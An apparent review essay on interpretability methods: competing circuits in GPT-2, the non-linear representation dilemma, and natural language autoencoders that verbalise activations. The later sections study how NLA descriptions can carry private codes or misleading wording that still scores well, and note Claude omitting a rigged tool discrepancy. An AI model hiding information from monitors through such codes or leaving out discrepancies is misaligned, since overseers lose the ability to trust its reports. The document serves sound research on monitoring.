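It is tempting to conclude that GPT-2 has many separate mechanisms for this task. Chen and colleagues contrast their circuits with the backup heads that Wang and colleagues had found, which take over only when researchers disable the usual heads. They believe that their circuits are all active when the model runs normally. But they tested each circuit with the rest of the network at zero, which is far from normal. When they instead removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing, although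 93% of the second circuit's connections were still in place. The second circuit is therefore not a spare that keeps working without the first. (This result is partly by design, because the search favours circuits whose removal ruins the model's performance.)

The team's theoretical argument suggests a better interpretation, that the circuits are different samples from one mechanism spread across much of the network. If the output is roughly a sum of small contributions from many connections, a huge number of different subsets will add up to nearly the same total. The model gives the right answer as long as that total favours "Mary" by a wide enough margin. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that a circuit can be meaningful without being *the* mechanism for a task.

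Counting shared connections also treats them all as equally important. The 11 that appeared in every circuit were over 90% accurate on their own, and just three of them reached 86.7%. Those three form a single path from the input through the first MLP and an attention head in the eleventh layer to the output. So although the circuits share few connections, those few are enough to get most answers right.

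However, the full model can do without this path. Cutting any one of the path's three connections breaks it, but accuracy stays at 99.8% or higher. Cutting any two reduces accuracy to about 31%. Since one cut already breaks the path, the second must lower accuracy by disrupting other routes through the network that depend on these connections.

The three-connection circuit may not work the way the full model does. Its attention head is one of the negative name movers that Wang and colleagues identified, which lower the score of the name they attend to. In the full model, this head mostly attends to "Mary" and so lowers the score of the right answer. In the three-connection circuit, it receives no input that would direct its attention, so it probably attends to all the words about equally. It would then lower the score of "John" more than that of "Mary", because "John" occurs twice.

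Chen and colleagues also looked for circuits that avoid all three connections. They found none above 80% accuracy on the whole task, but they found accurate ones after splitting the sentences by whether the right name comes first or second. They take this as further evidence that no connection is essential. This evidence is weak because each half of the task is much easier than the whole. A circuit could solve either half by always repeating the name in the same position.

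Circuits differ less when they have to pass a stricter test. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits chosen only to get the right name with circuits chosen to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6% in the first case and 34% in the second. Much of the disagreement between circuits therefore comes from choosing them to reproduce so little of what the model does.

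### How any algorithm can fit any network

The results of interchange interventions, which seem more demanding than matching outputs, depend on the alignment map between the algorithm and the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if researchers may use any one-to-one map, however complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it.

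The proof makes four further assumptions. It must be possible to number all the inputs, as it is for texts. Every layer must give different inputs different activations. For each possible answer, every layer must have some activation that leads to it. The network must be large enough to give each step of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for language models, though not guaranteed.

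We can illustrate the proof with an absurd explanation of how a model completes the Dallas sentence. In this explanation, the model first finds the state's place in an alphabetical list, where Texas is 43rd, and then looks up the capital that goes with 43. We want a map that makes this explanation pass every test.

Each sentence has its own activation, so the activation identifies the sentence. The map can therefore assign 43 (Texas) to the activation for the Dallas sentence and 5 (California) to the one for the Oakland sentence. A researcher then takes the Dallas sentence and replaces the 43 with a 5. No real sentence produces this combination, so whoever builds the map can match it to any unused activation that makes the model answer "Sacramento". One of the assumptions guarantees that such activations exist. The same method works for every other exchange, because there are always more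 unused activations than exchanges. The explanation then gets a perfect score even if the model has never used an alphabetical list, because the right answers are built into the map.

Sutter and colleagues tested how far this happens in practice. They used a simple algorithm for the task with Mary and John, which first determines the order of the names and then chooses one. They trained maps of varying complexity to fit this algorithm to models from the Pythia family. The most complex maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy even on models with random weights, which could not do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that the network solves the task. The solution must have come from training the maps.

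Complex maps also erased differences between layers. In a network trained to compare two pairs of objects, linear maps fit the expected algorithm well in the first layers and much worse in the third. This difference seemed to show where the network stored the result of each comparison. With non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss steps that the network represents non-linearly, but if they allow any map, no explanation can fail the test. There is no principled way to choose a limit between these two extremes.

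### What does a rock compute?

Philosophers had already met this problem in asking what makes it true that a physical object carries out a computation (Hilary Putnam, 1988; John Searle, 1992). If the object's states only had to correspond to the steps of a program, a rock warming in the sun would be running the program, because we could label its first state "step 1", its next state "step 2", and so on. Searle said that by this standard the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor.

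David Chalmers, another philosopher, replied that a program also determines what would have happened with different inputs, and that its parts must correspond to parts of the object that have the same causal relations. The labels on the rock meet neither condition. Geiger and colleagues see causal abstraction as a way to make this reply precise. They point out that Sutter and colleagues' theorem strengthens the old argument, because it applies even to explanations that correctly predict the effects of changes to the network.

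Geiger and colleagues nevertheless accept that, in a minimal sense, the network implements all these algorithms. Changing the Dallas activation as the map specifies would produce "Sacramento", so the map correctly describes how to control the network. But they deny that every correct description of this kind is a good explanation.

### Linear maps and simple maps

The usual restriction to linear maps prevents the extreme result. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task. The restricted test therefore measures at least something about the network.

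But networks don't necessarily represent everything linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, though researchers disagree about whether this counts as non-linear. They also say they can't formally justify their intuition that the Pythia results favour linear representations. A linear map can still contribute part of the answer, since it sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

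More than one explanation can pass even when the maps are restricted. Méloux and colleagues matched the steps of their algorithms only to sets of neurons, without rotating the activations, and still found 159 perfect matches in a network with six hidden neurons.

Another option is to allow complex maps but prefer simple ones. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, simpler and simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. The complexity required therefore depends on the network, and researchers could report it alongside the score and the result for an untrained network. But they would still have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map. Researchers had the same debate about probes, small classifiers trained to read information from activations, and never settled it.

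Quine agreed that any sensible linguist would translate a word as "rabbit" rather than "undetached rabbit part". But he regarded this as a practical rule for writing translation manuals, not as a discovery about what the speakers mean.

### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues propose testing whether an explanation predicts what happens in cases that played no part in finding it. Simplicity alone isn't enough to pass this test. Their example is a child who succeeds at the task with two pairs, one of shapes and one of faces. If the child follows the three-step algorithm, the child should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. If the child fails with arrows, the explanation was wrong or too general.

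Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their complex maps. The maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but scored low on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. The algorithm doesn't depend on particular names, so it should apply to Alice and Bob as well as to Mary and John. The maps had evidently learned about the training names rather than how the model handles names in general.

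This is the best of the replies because it gives a reason other than taste for preferring one map to another. It may also explain why linear maps have been useful. Geiger and colleagues report that Huang and others found that steps located with linear maps helped predict how well a model would do on unusual versions of a task. For instance, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might give the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars. If the model converts the input into the form its usual procedure uses, it will probably answer correctly.

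Prediction can't guarantee a unique explanation either. Two explanations might agree on every new case anyone tries, and whether an explanation passes can depend on which cases researchers choose. If Sutter and colleagues had tested only new sentences with old names, the complex maps would have passed.

### When are two explanations the same?

Before asking which of two explanations is right, we should check that they differ. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two explanations are equivalent if they fit exactly the same models. By this standard, the two XOR algorithms would have to fit all the same networks to be equivalent, so it isn't enough that they both fit the same small network.

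Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva use a test called Congruity, which compares two models without requiring a description of either algorithm. They make variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm as it was. They then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If the two models share an algorithm, it should be a toss-up. Each of $n$ rounds makes this comparison once from each model's side, and if the model's own variant is closer $s$ times in all, the score is

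$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If the model's own variant is closer about half the time, $s \approx n$ and the score is near 1. If it is always closer, $s = 2n$ and the score is 0.

To calibrate the test, they used a task in which a model must decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms into networks by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. Variants of the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms but 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the test also picked up broader similarities.

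On the task with Mary and John, pairs of different-sized models scored an average of 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, while pairs of one GPT-2 model and one Pythia model averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that each family uses its own circuit. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one.

Congruity has the same problems as the approaches above. To make the variants, Sun and Toneva need to know which parts lie outside the circuit, and Chen and colleagues found that a single task can have many circuits. The definition also requires a limit on alignment maps, because without one every algorithm for a task would fit the same networks and count as equivalent. Sun and Toneva's test helps show whether two models work alike, but it can't identify the right explanation of either one.

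### Disagreements that matter

Some explanations differ only in notation. One researcher may write 1 where another writes 0, or describe the same activations with different axes. Similarly, a trader who buys rabbits from Quine's villagers can ignore the difference between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part", because either translation leads to the same purchase. Explanations can also differ in detail without competing. "First Texas, then Austin" is compatible with a graph of a thousand features that includes those two steps. Méloux and colleagues excluded such cases by comparing only explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail.

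Each of the 159 perfect matches in the XOR network correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a particular set of neurons, so they don't contradict each other about any of the interventions they cover. They conflict only if each is taken to be the one algorithm that the network uses. That conflict matters to a user if it leads to different expectations about something beyond those interventions.

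One such case is an attempt to remove an ability. Suppose a developer wants GPT-2 to stop completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, and believes that it completes them through the three-connection path. The developer would expect a single cut to be enough, but after that cut the model would still be right more than 99% of the time. A developer who knew that the mechanism was spread across the network would expect this and test the whole model after every cut.

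Researchers also disagree about interventions that might work by activating a normally dormant part of the network. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which Makelov and others warned that this can make an explanation misrepresent the mechanism, while Wu and others replied that the explanation still predicts and controls the model's behaviour. Someone who wants to steer the model can accept that reply, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the model does without intervention, because the two sides expect different things in that case.

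When two explanations score equally well, a user should look for an input or a change to the network for which they predict different results, and then try it. Quine's linguist might never find such a case, but researchers often can. For example, the complex maps for Pythia looked as good as any explanation could until Sutter and colleagues tested them with different names.

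## Does rebuilding the original from its explanation show that the explanation is true?

Another way to test an explanation is to give it to someone who can't see the original and ask them to rebuild the original from it. If they succeed, the explanation must contain the information they needed. Researchers have recently begun to test descriptions of activations this way, and survey researchers have long tested translations similarly.

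### Back-translation

Suppose researchers want to use an English health questionnaire in Brazil. One translator puts it into Portuguese, and a second, who has not seen the English, translates the Portuguese back. The researchers then compare the two English versions. This method, called back-translation, is appealing partly because the researchers don't need to know Portuguese. Tyupa, in *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Translation as a Quality Assessment Tool*, lists psychology, marketing, education and nursing among the fields that use it.

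The psychologist Richard Brislin did the most to popularize back-translation. For *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (1970), he had 94 bilingual people at the University of Guam, who represented ten languages, translate or back-translate six essays. *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires* (Coulthard, 2013) recounts three reasons Brislin gave why the back-translation of a bad translation might still match the original.

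First, the two translators may share a rule that pairs words with different meanings. Brislin's example was "amigo" and "friend". If Spanish speakers use "amigo" more loosely than English speakers use "friend", they will report having more friends, even though the back-translation matches the original perfectly. Second, the back-translator may work out what a poor translation was meant to say and correct it. Third, the first translator may keep the grammar of the original, which makes the text easy to translate back but useless to people who speak only the other language.

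Brislin concluded that researchers can show that two versions are equivalent by studying how people respond to each. In one procedure he described, one bilingual group answers the first half of a questionnaire in one language and the second half in the other, and another bilingual group does the reverse. If a question keeps getting different answers in the two languages, the researchers retranslate or drop it. Sinaiko and Brislin (1973) compared back-translation of technical English into Vietnamese with tests of what readers learned from the text and how well they could perform a task with it.

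Translation guidelines have since added other safeguards. *Back-Translation Guidelines* calls for an independent back-translator who does not know the questionnaire. In guidelines for international surveys, Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) recommend that at least two translators work in parallel, a team review their drafts, and an adjudicator approve the result. They also recommend pretesting.

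Coulthard thinks expert translators make back-translation unnecessary. He had two experts translate a questionnaire and discuss their choices, then commissioned a back-translation of a preliminary draft. The back-translation revealed no new problems and missed many that the experts had discussed. This was only one questionnaire, but Brislin's reasons explain why the method would miss so much.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

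Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar test for activations. Nobody knows exactly what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. The researchers therefore count a description as good if a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. The activation verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the activation reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built NLAs for three Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Each NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of the model whose activations the NLA will describe.

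The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description and contains a placeholder token. The researchers rescale the activation and insert it in place of the list of numbers that would normally represent this token. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages about the activation.

The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description inside its own prompt. It then multiplies its activation at the last token by a learned matrix and adds a fixed vector to estimate the original activation.

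Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original and the estimate:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2\right].$$

Here $h$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ is a description that the verbalizer AV writes for it, and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

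$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

This loss doesn't require the text to be readable. At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

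Claude wrote the summaries from the text, without seeing the activations, so the verbalizer first learned to imitate another model's guesses. This is similar to the human simulator in the vault example, which reports what a person would believe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training on these summaries "inevitably introduces unknown biases".

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes descriptions, the reconstructor estimates the activation from each one, and training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors. The reconstructor also learns to make better estimates from the same descriptions. Šekrst and Geld explain that a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the verbalizer close to the style it had after the warm start. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text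 even though the FVE rose.

The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

### Changing the rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line, mentioned a rabbit.

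In the description, the team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the team added the difference between them to Claude's own activation at the line break. When they added enough of it, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house".

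The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the team entirely replaced Opus's activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, the rhyme did not change. The same replacement worked consistently on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The plan in Opus may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may not be accurate enough.

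This experiment is closer to Brislin's comparison of responses than to back-translation, because Claude, not the reconstructor, produces the result. However, adding a "mouse" direction might make Claude write about mice regardless of what it had planned. A second experiment partly avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. When the team edited the description to say that even numbers were penalized, Claude gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The edit changed the description of the reward without naming an answer. But Claude's behaviour on this prompt was brittle, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

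### Readable text, false claims

A verbalizer and reconstructor trained together could develop a private code. To test for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training.

These tests would detect a code that depends on exact wording or order, but not one in which "mouse" stands for a rabbit, because a good paraphrase or French translation would still mention a mouse.

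The team also checked the descriptions' claims about the text the model was reading, and a substantial share were false. One false claim was that a text about Korean historical records referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the text did not mention. For the carrot couplet, the description included a quoted line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt.

Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. If better reconstruction required truer descriptions, the rate should have fallen. The descriptions became more informative on most of the team's tests, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

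### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction checks only whether a description identifies an activation, not whether its claims about the activation are true. They compare this to a police lineup. A witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick out the right person, but that doesn't confirm the witness's account of what the suspect did.

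In the main example, a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second claim would not change the score. Replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would not change the score either, as long as the new words did not change the reconstruction.

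The same can happen when both descriptions are true. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first suggests why a model might represent Texas while answering the question about the capital. If a reconstructor recovered only the concept of Texas from each description, both would get the same score.

In the rabbit experiment, changing the description changed Claude's behaviour, which is a possible objection to this argument. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit shows that "rabbit" picks out a state with some effect on the rhyme, but not that the state plays the role the description gives it. Evidence about its role came from steering Claude and observing what it wrote. They add that a misleading word would have scored equally well if it had led the reconstructor to the same state.

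Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related point. Take any NLA and swap "rabbit" and "mouse" wherever the verbalizer writes either word. Then make the reconstructor swap them back before it reads the text. If $\sigma$ is the swap, the new pair computes

$$(\mathrm{AR}\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ\mathrm{AV})=\mathrm{AR}\circ\mathrm{AV}.$$

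Every activation gets the same reconstruction as before, so the score stays the same, but the descriptions now mislead anyone who reads them. The proof covers every one-to-one relabelling of the texts, so no reconstruction score can guarantee that the words mean what a reader thinks they mean.

The proof doesn't show that training produces misleading descriptions, but an experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï cites, comes closer. They warm-started an NLA on implausible descriptions, and after training it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA. A judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one. The plausibility of an NLA's text therefore seems to depend heavily on the warm start and hardly at all on how well the text reconstructs the activation.

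Denamganaï also tested whether descriptions help a reader tell true statements from false ones. The tests used publicly released NLAs for two downloadable models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, with more than 90 conversations per model. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation, then made false versions by changing one or two details. A second language model read only the NLA's description and had to pick the true account.

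Some of these choices are easy to guess, so Denamganaï measured how much the right description helped compared with one from another conversation. The right description closed about 12% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score for Qwen, and about 25% for Gemma. Given the transcript of the conversation instead, the second model closed 92% to 100% of the gap. Descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from. On that task, automated readers closed 58% to 74% of the gap for Qwen.

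This fits Šekrst and Geld's distinction, although the altered details concerned the conversation, not the activation's role in the computation. In another experiment, which did concern the computation, Denamganaï examined whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A simple classifier could detect this from the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

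### Checking one claim at a time

A single score for a whole description may not show which of its claims matter. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) audited claims separately, using the released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. Dingeto replaced one specific claim with a false alternative, left the rest of the description unchanged, and gave the edited description to the reconstructor. If the reconstruction became noticeably worse, Dingeto counted the claim as "grounded".

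The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect reconstruction. This scale measures the similarity of directions, so the score is not an FVE. A claim counted as grounded if changing it lowered the score by more than 0.05. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% were grounded. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10.

For nearly all the specific claims, the audit found no sign that the high score depended on them, so the score is no reason to believe them. This doesn't mean that 98% of the claims were false, since a claim can be true even if the reconstructor ignores it.

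The 2% is a lower bound because the reconstructor is not very sensitive. In Dingeto's control, it detected a topic that the activation was known to encode only 28% of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims equally often, the true share would be about 7% or 8%. This estimate is rough because the control used a different procedure. The audit may also miss a grounded claim that the description repeats, because changing one mention leaves the others in place.

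Careless editing causes the opposite error, making too many claims appear grounded. Nearly a third of one language model's edits were invalid, mostly because they changed more than the intended claim, and this made the share of grounded claims appear about seven times too high. Dingeto therefore used another model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

Dingeto altered whole descriptions to find out what the score did depend on. Paraphrasing them kept 89% of the score, shuffling their words kept 37%, and hiding content words, such as nouns and verbs, kept only 4%. The reconstructor evidently relies on the general subject of the text. Simple classifiers were about three times less accurate at recovering specific facts from the activation than at recovering the general subject. The activation therefore probably lacked many of the details, and the verbalizer could not have read them from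 it.

A reconstructor can produce nearly the right activation from a rough idea of the text's topic, even if the names and dates in the description are wrong. This resembles Brislin's second reason, that a back-translator can make sense of a poor translation.

### Private codes

Dingeto found a different failure in small models trained on stories. A program generated the stories from templates, so the correct content was always known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. Dingeto took the activation after the model had read about the compass but before it reached the juggling.

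The NLA's description scored 0.94, although four of its five claims were false:

| Claim in the description | In the story | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Her name is Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | forest | 0.10 |
| She carries a mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| She finds a shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended most on the claim that Mia paints. But the model had not yet processed the text saying what Mia would do, so "paint" could not describe any information it had about her activity. The verbalizer and reconstructor had learned to use the word to pass on other information. Dingeto calls this a private code, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depends on and that works only between the two models trained together. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training.

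To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen this verbalizer's output. Where codes had appeared, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. The new reconstructor still depended on the true claims, so it was not simply worse at reading descriptions.

This is similar to hiring an independent back-translator, though Dingeto doesn't make that comparison. Back-translators usually must not see the original. An NLA's reconstructor already meets this condition, because it receives only the text. But it was trained with the same verbalizer throughout, and was corrected against the original activation after each attempt. Two human translators who worked like this might come to use "market" for "forest" without noticing a problem. A back-translator therefore also has to be independent of the first translator.

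Independent reconstructors can still share conventions. For example, two that learned from summaries by the same model might share its mistakes. An independent reconstructor also can't expose a false detail that no reconstructor uses.

Private codes seem to matter less in the released NLAs. Denamganaï tested the Qwen and Gemma reconstructors on each other's descriptions. Gemma's reconstructor did about as well on Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own did. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's on some tests, which suggests some private conventions. But both NLAs were poor at separating true accounts from false ones, so private codes can't be the main cause of that failure.

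Dingeto proposes training the original model to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations, so that a simple classifier can check the verbalizer's claims about them. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, this raised the share of true words in the verbalizer's statements from 6% to 44%. The method helps only with facts that developers choose in advance, and most of the benefit disappeared after a few hundred steps of further training without it. The check also shows only that the model stores a fact, not that the model uses it.

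### Reading for themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat the reconstruction score as proof that a description is true. They advise reading descriptions for their themes and being sceptical of details. In their tests, general claims, such as that a text was about records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, were right more often than claims about a particular name or quotation. Even the false claims were usually related to the text.

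They also trust claims more when they recur. When they ran the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a text, claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. Recurrence is useful evidence, but weaker than agreement between independent sources, because the same verbalizer is describing neighbouring activations that probably have much in common.

The reconstructor helps a little in telling true claims from false ones. On average, deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. Šekrst and Geld point out that deleting a false claim also increased the error more if the claim was related to the text. They take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right subject, and true claims are usually the closest. All the claims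 tested were about the text, so the results don't show how often descriptions are wrong about what the model is doing with it.

The strongest part of the defence is that the team checked its findings by other methods. For instance, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. The team therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they found such examples in the data.

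In another case, the team rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that Claude had already worked out the answer and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this account. In both cases, the evidence for the NLA's hypothesis came from elsewhere. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) makes this a general rule, treating NLA descriptions as hypotheses until an intervention confirms them.

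Šekrst and Geld agree with the rule but object that it is hardest to follow where people most want to use NLAs. Training data or an attribution graph may explain why a model switched to Russian. But there may be no independent record for checking a claim that a model has a hidden goal or suspects it is being tested. They recommend reporting claims that identify an activation separately from claims about what it does. They also recommend publishing the rate of false claims about the text as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check.

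They also propose a test for individual claims about what an activation does. Researchers would edit only that claim in the explanation and run the reconstructor on both versions. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support the claim. If it changes, they can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation, as in the rabbit experiment, and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

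Even a successful result may not show what the original activation was. Šekrst and Geld note that in the experiment with the odd numbers, Claude may have responded to the added difference as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers were penalized. If so, its response doesn't settle whether the original activation was a belief about the reward or something else that affects the answer. They therefore allow for ablation as well as steering. If an activation makes a model soften bad news, removing it should make the bad news blunter.

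## How much may an explanation leave out?

An explanation can mislead readers even if every statement in it is true, because it can leave out something important. For example, "first Texas, then Austin" describes a real route to the answer, but it omits a shortcut that bypasses Texas, which is also in the graph for the Dallas sentence. An explanation is complete if it includes everything that contributes to the behaviour, and minimal if it includes nothing superfluous.

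### Testing for missing parts

Wang and colleagues turned both ideas into tests for their circuit in GPT-2 small. The output test compares the average logit difference of the full model, $F(M)$, with that of the circuit, $F(C)$. The completeness test repeats the comparison after removing the same parts from both. For every set $K$ of parts in the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

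should be small. (The completeness score for attribution graphs is a different measure.)

Wang and colleagues explain the need for this test with a model that has two identical branches and gives the right answer if either one works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is 4 if branch A or branch B works and 0 if neither does. A circuit that contains only A scores 4, the same as the model, so it passes the output test. Removing A from both leaves nothing in the circuit, so it scores 0, but the model still scores 4 because of B. The incompleteness score is therefore 4, the worst possible in this example. A circuit with both branches passes because it matches the model in each case, scoring 4 without A and 0 without A and B.

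The same example shows why minimality needs care. If we remove A from the two-branch circuit, nothing changes, so A looks superfluous. So does B. The minimality test therefore looks for some set $K$ of other parts such that removing a part $v$ as well makes a large difference:

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|.$$

For A, that set is B. With B already gone, removing A takes the score from 4 to 0.

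The real circuit has 26 heads, which can form about 67 million sets, so the team could test only a sample. Random sets gave low incompleteness scores, as did whole groups such as the name movers. The team then searched for the worst sets by adding one head at a time, and found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads with different roles, and the team could not say what they had in common. The circuit is evidently missing something that the tests on random sets and whole groups did not detect.

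The team also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46, but the smaller circuit did badly on completeness even with random sets. Comparing outputs alone would therefore have favored the less complete circuit.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes most incompleteness to arrangements like the two branches. It describes circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes separately.

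Most methods look for circuits by "noising". They run the model on a normal input, corrupt one connection at a time, and keep the connections that change the answer. "Denoising" starts from a corrupted input and restores one connection at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. The two procedures detect different gates:

| Gate | Effect of corrupting one input | Effect of restoring one input |
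|---|---|---|
| AND | large | none |
| OR | none | large |
| ADDER | partial | partial |

Someone who runs both the noising and denoising searches can therefore sort connections by gate type. Connections that only noising detects belong to AND gates, those that only denoising detects belong to OR gates, and those that both detect belong to ADDER gates. This works only if the two searches return circuits of similar size. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections.

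A step-by-step search by noising usually keeps only one input of each OR gate. It removes the first input it tries, because the gate still works with the second, and then has to keep the second. Which input it keeps depends on the order of the search, so repeated searches can return different circuits for the same task. For one method, adding denoising reduced the average difference between two circuits of 1,000 connections by about 90 connections on the sentences about Mary and John.

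The gates also show why the smallest circuit depends on the test. In a toy example, an AND gate and an OR gate, each with two inputs, both feed an ADDER gate, which makes six connections. Five are enough to reproduce the output, because the circuit can do without one input of the OR gate. Chen and colleagues test completeness more simply than Wang's team did, by checking that removing the whole circuit ruins the model's performance. This test also takes five connections, but a different five. The circuit must include both inputs of the OR gate but only one input of the AND gate, because removing one is enough to break the AND gate. Passing both tests takes all six connections.

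The team tried the combined procedure on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Removing the resulting circuits damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. OR gates nearly always joined heads with the same role, while AND gates typically joined heads with different roles. But these circuits reproduced the model's outputs no better than ordinary ones, and Chen and colleagues concede that the benefit so far is mostly theoretical. The proportions of the three gates also varied with the search method, so we can learn little about GPT-2 itself from them.

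### How size buys accuracy

Each part added to a circuit makes it harder to read, and later additions tend to achieve less. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) measured this for a very simple behaviour, predicting the next token from the current one alone. They looked for small subsets of a model's weights that could do this with nearly all the other weights set to zero. To score a subset, they correlated the surprisal (negative log probability) it gave each token with the surprisal calculated from the actual frequencies of token pairs.

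In Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights, a subset of 500,000 reached an estimated correlation of 0.92, and one of fewer than 2 million reached 0.96. The correlation levelled off at around 10 million weights, and the best subset of any size reached 0.99. In models of very different sizes, the correlation levelled off at about the same number of weights.

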